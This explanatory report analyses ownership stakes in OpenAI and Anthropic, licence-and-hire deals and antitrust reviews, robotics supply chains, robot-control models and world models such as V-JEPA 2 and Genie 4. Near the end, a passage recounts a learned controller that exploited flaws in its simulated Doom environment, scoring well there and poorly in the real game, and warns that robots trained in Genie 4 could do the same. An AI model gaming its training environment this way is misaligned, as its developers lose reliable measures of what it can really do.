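Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. OpenAI has since raised up to $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, in a round that Microsoft did not join, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars*. If all that money became new shares, Microsoft's stake fell to about 23%. Nvidia invested $30 billion in the same round, which works out at a stake of 3–4%. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July 2026.

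The stakes given for Amazon and Google are those expected after Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic's prospectus names only these two companies as significant shareholders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of less than 5% can go unnamed, so Microsoft and Nvidia, which have both invested in Anthropic, probably each own less than 5%.

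Microsoft's most valuable right is its licence to OpenAI's technology, which lasts until 2032. The October 2025 agreement extended it to models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence. Before that agreement, Microsoft could have lost access as soon as OpenAI declared it had built such a system. In April 2026 the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion. Microsoft can use much of what OpenAI builds but does not direct OpenAI's research, and it has begun to train its own models.

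Amazon tied its investment in OpenAI to business between the two companies. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its cloud contract, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Amazon would have been released from paying the last $35 billion of its investment if the cloud agreement had ended early.

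Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Amazon also holds notes that would take its stake to 23.8% if converted into shares, but it has chosen to keep a cap on its ownership. Anthropic's founders keep control through a separate class of shares. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires notification for purchases of voting shares, so non-voting stakes like these can grow very large without notification.

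Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic than their lack of votes suggests. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, reports that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through the two companies' clouds. They kept about 16% of those sales, and they can see Anthropic's prices. They also supply much of its computing power, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that conflicts of interest could harm its access to compute. Anthropic has some protection, because either company would lose revenue to the other by treating it badly, and Microsoft now sells Anthropic's models too.

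Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic therefore does not justify adding Anthropic's capabilities to Google's in a forecast. The stake is worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value, which is too little to make Google hold back its own lab to benefit Anthropic.

### Recruitment

A company that recruits people one at a time gets their skill and whatever they remember of their former employer's methods, but no code, data or patents. Taking those secretly would break the law. The company does not need anyone's permission to recruit this way, because merger law does not apply to ordinary hiring. California, where many AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

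In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this movement using a database of about 535 million employment records. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and counted a move whenever someone left such a job for a different company. They treated subsidiaries as part of their parent, so DeepMind counts as Alphabet. The study covers moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

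AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the share of AI hires made by the tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. Other hiring was even more concentrated, with the top tenth of companies making about 83% of hires throughout.

Past success in AI hiring also helped companies hire more. Li and colleagues modelled a company's chance of attracting the next worker as proportional to *k*^α, where *k* is the number of workers it has already attracted. If α is 1, a company with ten times the past hires attracts ten times as many new ones. For AI workers in the United States α was 1.046, or about 11 times as many. For other workers it was 0.965, or about 9 times as many. The advantage is statistically clear but small, and it may reflect lasting differences in pay or reputation as well as past hiring.

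The group of leading companies was less stable than these figures suggest. The study ranks companies by PageRank, a score that rises when a company attracts workers from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth for AI workers were still there a year later, against 90.5% for other workers. This is limited evidence of competition at the frontier. The American network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so its top tenth contained over two hundred, and most of the turnover could have been near the bottom of that group. Some of it may also be noise, since AI workers' moves are rarer than other moves and a few resignations can change a company's rank. In 2022 the first five places belonged to Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

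The study also misses the most important moves of recent years because it excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If researchers were leaving Google for OpenAI while Google hired from banks and carmakers, the data would show only Google's gains.

### Does the capability survive the move?

Many workers who join a company through a takeover soon leave. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), the management researcher J. Daniel Kim used US Census employment data to compare workers gained through takeovers of high-technology start-ups with regular hires at the same companies. About 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of the regular hires. Kim argues that acquired workers leave more often because, unlike regular hires, they did not choose their employer. Acquired workers who preferred working at start-ups were the most likely to leave, and some founded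 companies that competed with the buyer.

If Kim is right about the cause, licence-and-hire deals should retain staff better than takeovers, because each employee has to accept a job offer. Amazon's deal with Adept, the one case with a public record of departures, is not encouraging. GeekWire reported in February 2026 that David Luan, Adept's former chief, was leaving Amazon, where he had led the AGI laboratory, less than two years after he arrived. By then, four of Adept's five co-founders had left. This is only one case, and it made the news because people were leaving, but the departures matter because founders are usually the people the buyer most wanted.

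Buyers now write contracts with this risk in mind. Israel National News reports in *Amazon announces $7.5 billion deal for Israeli AI technology* that Decart's founders have committed to Amazon for five years and that Amazon will pay in instalments. The share awards for Hugging Face's staff have the same purpose. Such terms keep people employed, but they cannot ensure that a team works as well inside a large company as it did outside.

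Companies sometimes buy a capability to shut it down. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied this in the drug industry by tracking drugs in development after another company bought them. Buyers were less likely to continue with a drug if they already had one in the same market that worked in the same way, especially where they faced little other competition. The paper estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions, made to end the project. These deals were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies had to notify the antitrust agencies.

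That percentage is hard to apply to AI. Researchers can see when a drug project stops because it has a name, a patent and a public record of trials, but AI research has no such register. A patent also prevents other companies from making the abandoned drug, whereas AI methods spread through publications and people who change jobs, so a buyer that shelved an AI project would often find a competitor working on the same idea within months. The concentration of killer acquisitions just below the notification threshold is still relevant, because licence-and-hire deals also escape notification.

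### Suppressing rivals or funding them

Mark Meador, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in a speech that companies may hire talent to keep it from their rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". This resembles the prediction in the 2014 LessWrong thread that Google would slow the development of general AI by giving DeepMind's programmers other work.

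Adept comes closest to being an example. When its researchers left for Amazon, it gave up its plans for general AI and turned to products it could sell to businesses. But Adept was already struggling to pay for training, and its founders said they could pursue the same research better inside Amazon, which had a growing team for the purpose. The move left one fewer independent competitor, but it is much less clear that it reduced the amount of research on general AI.

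Defenders of these deals reply that the prospect of a sale persuades investors to fund start-ups. Albergotti reported that takeovers had declined sharply under the antitrust policy of Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, and that this had made some kinds of start-up less attractive to investors. The sums in recent deals lend some support to this argument. Decart had raised more than $450 million since 2023 and is selling most of what it built for $7.5 billion. But Adept's investors only got their money back, which gives investors little reason to fund similar start-ups.

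Even where the argument holds, start-ups need a buyer, but not necessarily one of the largest companies. Anthropic negotiated to buy Decart for about $6 billion, then withdrew. If regulators had ruled out Amazon and Anthropic had gone ahead, Decart's owners would have received a fifth less than from Amazon, but still far more than they had invested. This is a reason to judge deals by how closely the buyer competes with the start-up, which is roughly what merger law already requires.

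### What the competition authorities have done

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has taken the broadest view of what counts as a merger. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and the accompanying licence amounted to acquiring a business, even though Microsoft bought no shares. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. British law also covers minority stakes that give "material influence" over a company. The authority concluded in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

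The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger but had no power to examine it. The EU's highest court had ruled in September 2024 that member states could not refer a deal to the Commission unless their own laws allowed them to review it, and the countries that had referred Inflection withdrew their requests. Italy has such a law, so the Run:ai referral remained possible. The Commission's 2024 analysis of generative AI, cited in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), listed partnerships and access to cloud services among the possible sources of market power.

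In the United States, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review. He said the previous administration's strict enforcement was partly to blame for driving companies to such deals. No authority had yet undone one, according to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. Ferguson said the FTC might issue guidance, but Mintz, in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), doubted that much enforcement would follow, given the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reported in September 2026 that the FTC had become less independent of the White House since a Supreme Court decision.

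The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, may be the more serious test. Officials have looked at Hugging Face, Run:ai and Groq. They have explored whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they also bought Groq processors, which would mean using its strength in one market to enter another. The investigation may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia hired Groq's engineers without waiting for approval, but it expects to wait until 2027 for Hugging Face. As long as that difference remains, companies that want to move quickly have good reason to prefer licence-and-hire deals to takeovers.

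## Robotics: who holds the bodies, the data and the models

Google bought eight robotics companies in 2013, and some people expected it to combine their machines with DeepMind's learning software. Google DeepMind now makes some of the leading models for controlling robots, but it runs them mostly on other companies' robots. Splitting the work between companies in this way is common in the industry. A useful robot needs a body, an onboard computer, a control model and data to train that model. It also needs a factory that can build it in quantity and a workplace with a use for it, and few companies have all of these.

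| Layer | Leading holders in late 2026 | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Body and actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) | Unitree, AgiBot and Fourier in China; Hyundai's Boston Dynamics, Apptronik, Figure and Tesla in the United States; ABB for factory arms | Low among designers, high for some parts |
| Onboard computer | Nvidia; Tesla for its own robots | High |
| Training data | Google DeepMind, Tesla, Figure, Physical Intelligence; public collections from universities | Low |
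| Control model | Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence, Figure, Nvidia, Tesla; OpenAI and Anthropic through their general models | Moderate, with frequent changes of leader |
| Factory capacity for humanoids | AgiBot and Unitree today; Hyundai and Tesla according to their plans | High |
| Places to deploy | Amazon, Walmart, Hyundai, Mercedes-Benz, Chinese manufacturers | Low |

### From camera image to movement

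Many of the new control models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a five-step process by which one of Google's models controls the G1, a small humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree.

1. Two cameras in the robot's head take pictures, one through an ordinary lens and one through a wide-angle lens. Other sensors measure the angles of the upper-body joints, the tilt and heading of the torso, and the robot's height.
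2. The model converts small patches of each picture, and each piece of the instruction, into lists of numbers. It learned from large collections of images and text how words relate to pictures, so it can connect "the green bin" with the right part of the image.
3. The model outputs an action chunk, a series of targets for the next 1.6 seconds. For the arms and hands these are joint angles. For the legs they are only a walking speed and a heading.
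4. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, turns the targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.
5. After 1.6 seconds the model takes in new pictures and plans the next chunk.

If the robot knocks over a cup early in a chunk, it therefore carries on with the old plan for more than a second, although the balance controller keeps reacting. The division of work between the two programs also limits what the robot can do. The G1 has 29 joints without its hands, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026): six in each leg, three at the waist and seven in each arm. The model can steer the legs across a room by sending the controller only a walking speed and a heading, but it has to send more detailed instructions to make a foot push a box aside.

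Models differ in how they produce the numbers in step 3. RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 levels and output the number of a level as if it were a word. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, took a different approach with its π0 model in 2024. It added a smaller network, the action expert, which turns random numbers into smooth motion. In training, the program mixes a recorded movement *A* with random noise *ε*:

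*A*(τ) = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise (τ = 0) and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction to produce a whole chunk of movement at once.

The recorded movements come mostly from people steering a robot through a task by remote control. Text and pictures from the web can teach a model what a rubbish bag is, but they contain very little about how hard to pull its strings. This gap is the main reason to think a company with a strong general model might also gain from owning robots.

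Longer jobs need a planner, which in Google's system is a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. It works out the steps of a job, calls the vision-language-action model for each one and checks whether it succeeded (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Such jobs can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

### Bodies and the factories that build them

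China builds most of the world's humanoid robots. Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025, including roughly 5,200 from AgiBot, a Shanghai company, and 4,200 from Unitree, though Unitree put its own total above 5,500. Omdia's figures give the two companies market shares of about 40% and 32%, which contribute 40² + 32² ≈ 2,600 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, well above the 1,800 at which American merger guidelines consider a market highly concentrated. But the market is so small and new that the ranking could change within a year, and neither company is part of a technology conglomerate.

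Boston Dynamics, which Google sold in 2017, now belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai. Its Atlas humanoid can lift 110 pounds, but the company was building only four a month in May 2026, according to *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026). That month it told investors it planned to make 30,000 humanoids by 2028, of which 25,000 would work in Hyundai and Kia car factories. At four a month, building 30,000 would take over 600 years. Experts estimate that an Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build and that the cost would fall to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000. Unitree's G1, which is much smaller and weaker, was priced at $16,000 when it launched in 2024. On 7 October 2026 Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for AI, became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, which had lost several senior managers earlier in the year.

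Tesla's plans are larger still. Elon Musk has said that Tesla will build a million Optimus humanoids a year at its factory in Fremont, California, though Pearl calls the company's claims outlandish. Like Hyundai, Tesla has experience mass-producing complicated machines, which may matter more than either company's current output. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owned Boston Dynamics after Google and before Hyundai, has invested in established kinds of robot. In October 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics division of ABB, one of the largest makers of factory robot arms, for about $5.4 billion.

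Robot makers depend on far fewer suppliers for some parts. Electric actuators need strong magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. After China restricted magnet exports in April 2025, Musk told investors that this had affected Optimus. A dispute over magnets could therefore delay several American robot makers at once, however good their control models are.

Meta built a humanoid prototype called Max in about three months with Fourier, a Shanghai start-up, according to NDTV's *Zuckerberg Wants To Give AI A Body. Meet Meta's New Humanoid Robot*, which relies on a report by The Information. Fourier supplied the hardware and what it had learned from three generations of its own robots, and the two companies together changed the proportions, head, cameras and hands. A Meta vice-president reportedly spent almost two months at Fourier's factory. Max is about five feet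 tall and weighs 48 kilograms. Meta wanted it to recognise a voice from five metres away and to signal whether it was listening or uncertain. In May 2026 Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a start-up that makes AI models for robots. Meta has been working on a second prototype since September.

Meta says that Max is for internal research and that it has no plans to sell the robots. It would also have trouble selling them in the United States, because the Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new models of Chinese humanoids in July 2026. The ban still allowed limited imports for testing, but the commission has since proposed tightening that exception. An American company can apparently get a good prototype quickly by working with a Chinese partner, but it will need another factory to make a product it can sell in the United States. The ban therefore makes American factory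 capacity, most of which is still only planned, more valuable to companies like Meta.

### The computer in the robot and the computer in the cloud

The onboard computer is the layer where a single company, Nvidia, is strongest. Meta's humanoid prototype, Max, runs on Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores*. When Nvidia put Jetson Thor on sale in August 2025, it named Amazon, Boston Dynamics, Figure and Meta among the early users. Tesla, which designs its own chips, is the main exception. Jetson computers run programs written in CUDA, so robot makers who change supplier have to rewrite their software, as Nvidia's data-centre customers do. Nvidia also publishes a robot-control model, GR00T, and sells software for simulating robots. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*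 (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia extended its alliance with Hyundai in June 2026. Nvidia thus supplies technology for robots from several competing companies without needing to build any itself.

Some models are too large to run on a robot's onboard computer. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google announced in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that this delays the processing of commands. Physical Intelligence, which also offers its models through the cloud, found that some customers had trouble with their network connections. Google makes a smaller model that runs on the robot for places where a delay or a lost connection would be unacceptable. If robots rely on large cloud models, the companies with the most data-centre compute will gain, Google in particular, while Nvidia will gain more if smaller models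 are good enough.

### Training data without a common owner

In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project tested whether robots of different makes could learn from one another's data. Google DeepMind organised it with universities and other institutions. They pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. The recordings used different cameras and kinds of arm, so training on all of them might not have helped any particular robot and could have made the models worse.

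The researchers trained two of Google's models on a mixture of the data. The smaller one, RT-1-X, was tested in laboratories at five universities that had little data of their own, and succeeded on average 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their robots. It did not help laboratories with plenty of data, apparently because it was too small to absorb so much variety. The larger model, RT-2-X, had 55 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and did better than its predecessor even in those laboratories.

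The strongest evidence of transfer came from testing Google's own robot on tasks that appeared only in data from another make of arm. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data alone, succeeded in 27.3% of attempts, and RT-2-X succeeded in 75.8%. When the researchers retrained RT-2-X without the other arm's data, its success rate fell to 42.8%. The Google robot had therefore gained skills from a machine with a different body, using recordings that Google did not make.

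Because the institutions pooled their data, no single company had to own all the robots. But the participants were less equal than their number suggests. Google supplied the large model and the compute to train it, and it released RT-1-X to the public but not RT-2-X. Although the pooled data was widely available, only organizations that could train the larger model could get the most out of it.

Companies have since found other ways to get data without operating many robots. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, is paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry, and plans to spend a billion dollars on this over a year (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*). The jump in the title is a sixfold rise in success at chores about a month into the programme. That could be a rise from 15% to 90% or from 2% to 12%, which would have very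 different commercial value. Money is the scarce resource in Figure's plan, and the large technology companies have more of it.

Google also makes some of its data by simulation. Gemini 4 Argon, its general model, takes a scene recorded by real cameras and generates thousands of simulated attempts at a task in it (Infobae, *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas*, 2026). In this case, a strong general model reduces the need for robots, because each real recording yields much more training data. The model also examines videos of failed attempts to help researchers find the cause. The same article reports that Google trained its robots' sense of touch on 5,000 hours of data from China, though no other account has confirmed this.

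### What the leading models can do

Google DeepMind's most detailed results are for Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026. The company measured them itself, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them by task. Apollo 2 is a humanoid made by Apptronik, a Texas company that Google has invested in. The Franka Duo is a pair of robot arms with two-fingered grippers.

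| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock-bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
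| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

Simple grippers did much better than human-like hands, but they were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The task alone can make a large difference. The same hand removed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, probably because lining up the thread needs more precision.

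In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls the model Google's most capable of its kind. Google tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks and found that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and that it worked 20% to 30% faster. If the gains in success rate are relative, a task that the previous version completed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

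The most impressive result comes from two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with a 96% success rate. The pilot ran on working production lines, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but the figure again comes from Google and nobody outside the company has checked it. If 96% is the rate for a single part and a tray holds ten, only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of trays would be right without a correction. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating the remaining 4% of failures would be difficult.

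Physical Intelligence provides the best comparison from a start-up. Its π0.7 model, from April 2026, folded T-shirts on an industrial two-armed robot with an 80% success rate, although the company had no folding data from that robot. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first try at folding a shirt with the same robot by remote control. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a single π0.7 model also matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The company made all these measurements itself.

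Physical Intelligence's demonstration with an air fryer is harder to interpret. The robot succeeded 5% of the time without detailed instructions and 95% of the time when a person guided it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The company presented the task as new to the robot because its own data contained only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. But the training data also included a public dataset in which another robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which The Decoder considered very close to the demonstrated task. The company concedes that with so much data it can hardly tell which tasks are new.

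The start-up Physical Intelligence also has technical and financial ties to Google. It built π0.7 on Gemma 3, a language model that Google lets anyone download, and CapitalG, an Alphabet investment fund, led a 2025 funding round that valued the start-up at $5.6 billion. But Google does not direct Physical Intelligence's research, and the two companies compete to supply models to robot makers.

### Language models that control robots by writing code

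Developers of general models may soon overtake both. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks control systems by how often one outscores another on the same robot benchmark. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of outscoring the other system by 10, so an 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. In late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, about 800 points above π0, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked second. Neither company makes robots, but both models, which control a robot by writing programs for it, ranked above every dedicated robot model in the index.

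Playground compared 21 language models and found that those better at programming were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher at robot control than its programming ability predicted. Playground believes developers have begun to train models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. Google's newest general model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is much better at programming than its predecessor but gained only 70 points at robot control. A company can therefore have a strong general model and a robotics division without its general model leading at robotics.

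The ranking exaggerates how useful these systems are today. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully finished one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Even a system that never failed would be too expensive at $11.50 per attempt, because three minutes of a worker's time costs $1 at $20 an hour. Playground projects a success rate of nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, but most of the recent jump came from two models released within eight days, which is weak evidence of a trend. Playground also sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits when people take its index seriously.

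### Does a model developer gain by owning robots?

A company that owns its robots can decide what they record, fit them with sensors that suit its model and install a new version of the model without asking anyone. It can also keep its rivals from seeing recordings of the robots' failures. But the evidence so far suggests that a company can get most of these advantages without owning the robots.

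One reason is that skills transfer between bodies more easily than they used to. Google DeepMind (2025) trained the first Gemini Robotics model mainly on one pair of robot arms, then adapted it to other arms and to an earlier Apollo humanoid. Parada reports that the company can now adapt its on-device model to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. If this holds outside Google's own tests, a model developer gains little from owning a particular robot. Parada has described the aim as an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot" in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Owning a robot maker may hurt a company that wants to supply all of them, since the others would then be buying from a competitor.

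Contracts can provide much of the rest. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets other companies upload recordings from their robots, adapt its models to their tasks and run them through the cloud. Its partners include a company that operates driverless wheel loaders and another whose robot learned, after four days of work with the service, to smooth the edges of parts used to build the robot itself. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that the company learns from these uses how to improve its models. The company therefore sees more kinds of work than it could arrange with its own robots.

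Ownership may matter more for reliability. Developers learn from failures, and a robot that fails 4% of the time produces one every 25 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it produces one every thousand, so collecting a thousand failures takes a million attempts. Ten robots that each make one attempt a minute would need 69 days of continuous operation to make that many, while Hyundai's planned 25,000 would need 40 minutes. Large fleets should therefore become more valuable as models improve, and the companies with the most places to deploy robots will have an advantage.

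The workplaces that use robots belong to many different companies. Amazon said in 2025 that it had more than a million robots in its warehouses, most of which move shelves or packages, and it has a licence to Covariant's robot-control model. Walmart has committed another $6 billion to warehouse automation from the American company Symbotic, including systems for 25 distribution centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The commitment came just after the Wall Street Journal reported that the machines couldn't handle some cartons and broke down too often. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to factories in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A developer that wants access to many workplaces therefore has many possible partners, though an American developer may find it hard to work with the Chinese factories.

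The closest thing to a direct test is to compare Tesla and Figure, which build their own robots and train their own models, with Google and Physical Intelligence, which rely mostly on other companies' robots. If owning both were a large advantage, Tesla and Figure should be ahead. But Exame noted in April that the field had no widely accepted benchmark, and outsiders cannot compare a company with its rivals when it reports progress against its own earlier models. For now there is no good evidence that the companies that own both are ahead.

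Relying on partners has its own risk, because a partner can change its mind. With Atlas, for example, Hyundai owns both Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot, and the factories where most of the robots are meant to work. Nvidia is Hyundai's partner in turning Atlas into an industrial product, and Boston Dynamics also has access to Google's newest robot models. If Hyundai used Nvidia's models or trained its own, Google could lose a valuable source of experience. Hyundai could also lose access to Google's models, just as Cursor is losing access to OpenAI's. Ownership alone doesn't determine which developer will learn from those 25,000 robots, so a forecaster should look at Hyundai's contracts.

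## Computer vision, world models and self-driving

Robots and driverless cars need computer vision, software that works out from camera images what is around them. To be good at vision, a company needs images or video, a way to train on them, a general visual model and, ideally, a product that records new images as people use it. Companies often publish their methods and models, but rarely the images their products record.

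Developers train vision models with or without labels, which are people's notes of what a picture shows, such as an outline drawn around a dog. In 2023 Meta released Segment Anything, a model that outlines any object in a picture. Annotators corrected outlines that an early version suggested, and Meta retrained the model on the corrections. As the model improved, the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. Eventually the model could draw outlines without help, and it produced over 99% of the 1.1 billion in the dataset Meta published.

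Self-supervised training needs no labels. The program hides part of each image or video clip, and the model learns to predict the missing part. Anyone with enough compute and a large collection of ordinary video can train a model this way.

### An open model: Meta's V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is a self-supervised video model with about a billion parameters. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, mostly from collections that researchers already used.

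In training, the program divides a clip into small blocks and hides many of them. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns the visible blocks *x* into lists of numbers that describe them. A predictor, *P*, then guesses the descriptions of the hidden blocks *y*. Training reduces the gap

| *P*(*E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*) |

where *Ē*(*y*) is the description that a slowly changing copy of the encoder gives the hidden blocks after processing the whole clip. The program does not adjust this copy directly to close the gap. If it did, the encoder could reach a gap of zero by describing every block with the same numbers, and would learn nothing. Predicting descriptions also spares the model from having to guess details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

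Meta then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, this time including the arms' movements. The result is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. To plan a movement, the program starts from a picture of the goal. It uses the model to predict the results of hundreds of possible movements, carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and plans again. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, which is too slow for most work.

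Meta released the code and the weights (the trained parameter values), and allowed commercial use. A robotics start-up could therefore start from Meta's weights, and would need only a few dozen hours of robot recordings to repeat the last step.

### A closed model: Google's Genie 4

V-JEPA 2 predicts descriptions, while Google's Genie models generate the pictures themselves. Training a model like this on internet video is hard because the video doesn't record which button the player pressed or how the driver turned the wheel.

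In 2024 Google published the first Genie, a model that learned to infer players' actions from video with no record of their commands. Google trained it on about 30,000 hours of video of platform games. One part compared successive frames and summarised the change between them as one of eight codes. Because there were so few codes, each came to stand for a common action, such as moving left or jumping. Another part learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code, so a user could play by choosing a code for every frame. Companies that operate cars or robots don't need to infer actions, because their machines record the commands along with the video.

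Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, generates a photorealistic, explorable scene with sound from a text or image prompt. The user can change the weather or add a person while the scene runs. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. But *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) had already claimed consistency for "a few minutes" at 24 frames a second. Google seems to have changed what it counts as consistent, so the doubling is hard to interpret.

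Google has not released the weights of Genie 4. It gave a small group of testers access to the model and planned to extend access to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan and to selected business partners. Google decides who gets access and can withdraw it.

### Why developers want world models

Robots can practise in simulation without damaging anything, and developers can run thousands of simulations at once. In *Project Genie*, Google also justifies its work on simulation by arguing that building AGI requires systems that can cope with the diversity of the real world, unlike its earlier programs for chess and Go. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which the general model Gemini 4 Argon divided robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, to rehearse each task before a real robot tried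 it.

Rehearsing in a simulation works only if the simulation is accurate where it matters. In a 2018 paper that Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits with popularising the term "world model", David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs in a learned simulation of the game *Doom*. When the simulation was at its most predictable, the program found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It scored 2,086 in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation more random, the trick stopped working, and the program scored 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

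Genie 4 is far more realistic, but The Free Press Journal reports that details can still drift in longer simulations. A robot trained in Genie 4 could learn to exploit such errors too. Developers need recordings from real machines to find out where a simulation is wrong, so world models reduce the need for real data but don't eliminate it.

### How easily vision models spread

Many companies besides Google and Meta build world models. Nvidia lets developers download its Cosmos models, and World Labs, another developer, now belongs to AMD. The video company Runway released its second world model a few months before Genie 4, and Alibaba has announced one, Happy Oyster. According to Mint, the start-up Decart is developing two, Lucy and Oasis. If a company with only about 120 employees can build world models, having one is a weak reason to expect a company to have a large lead.

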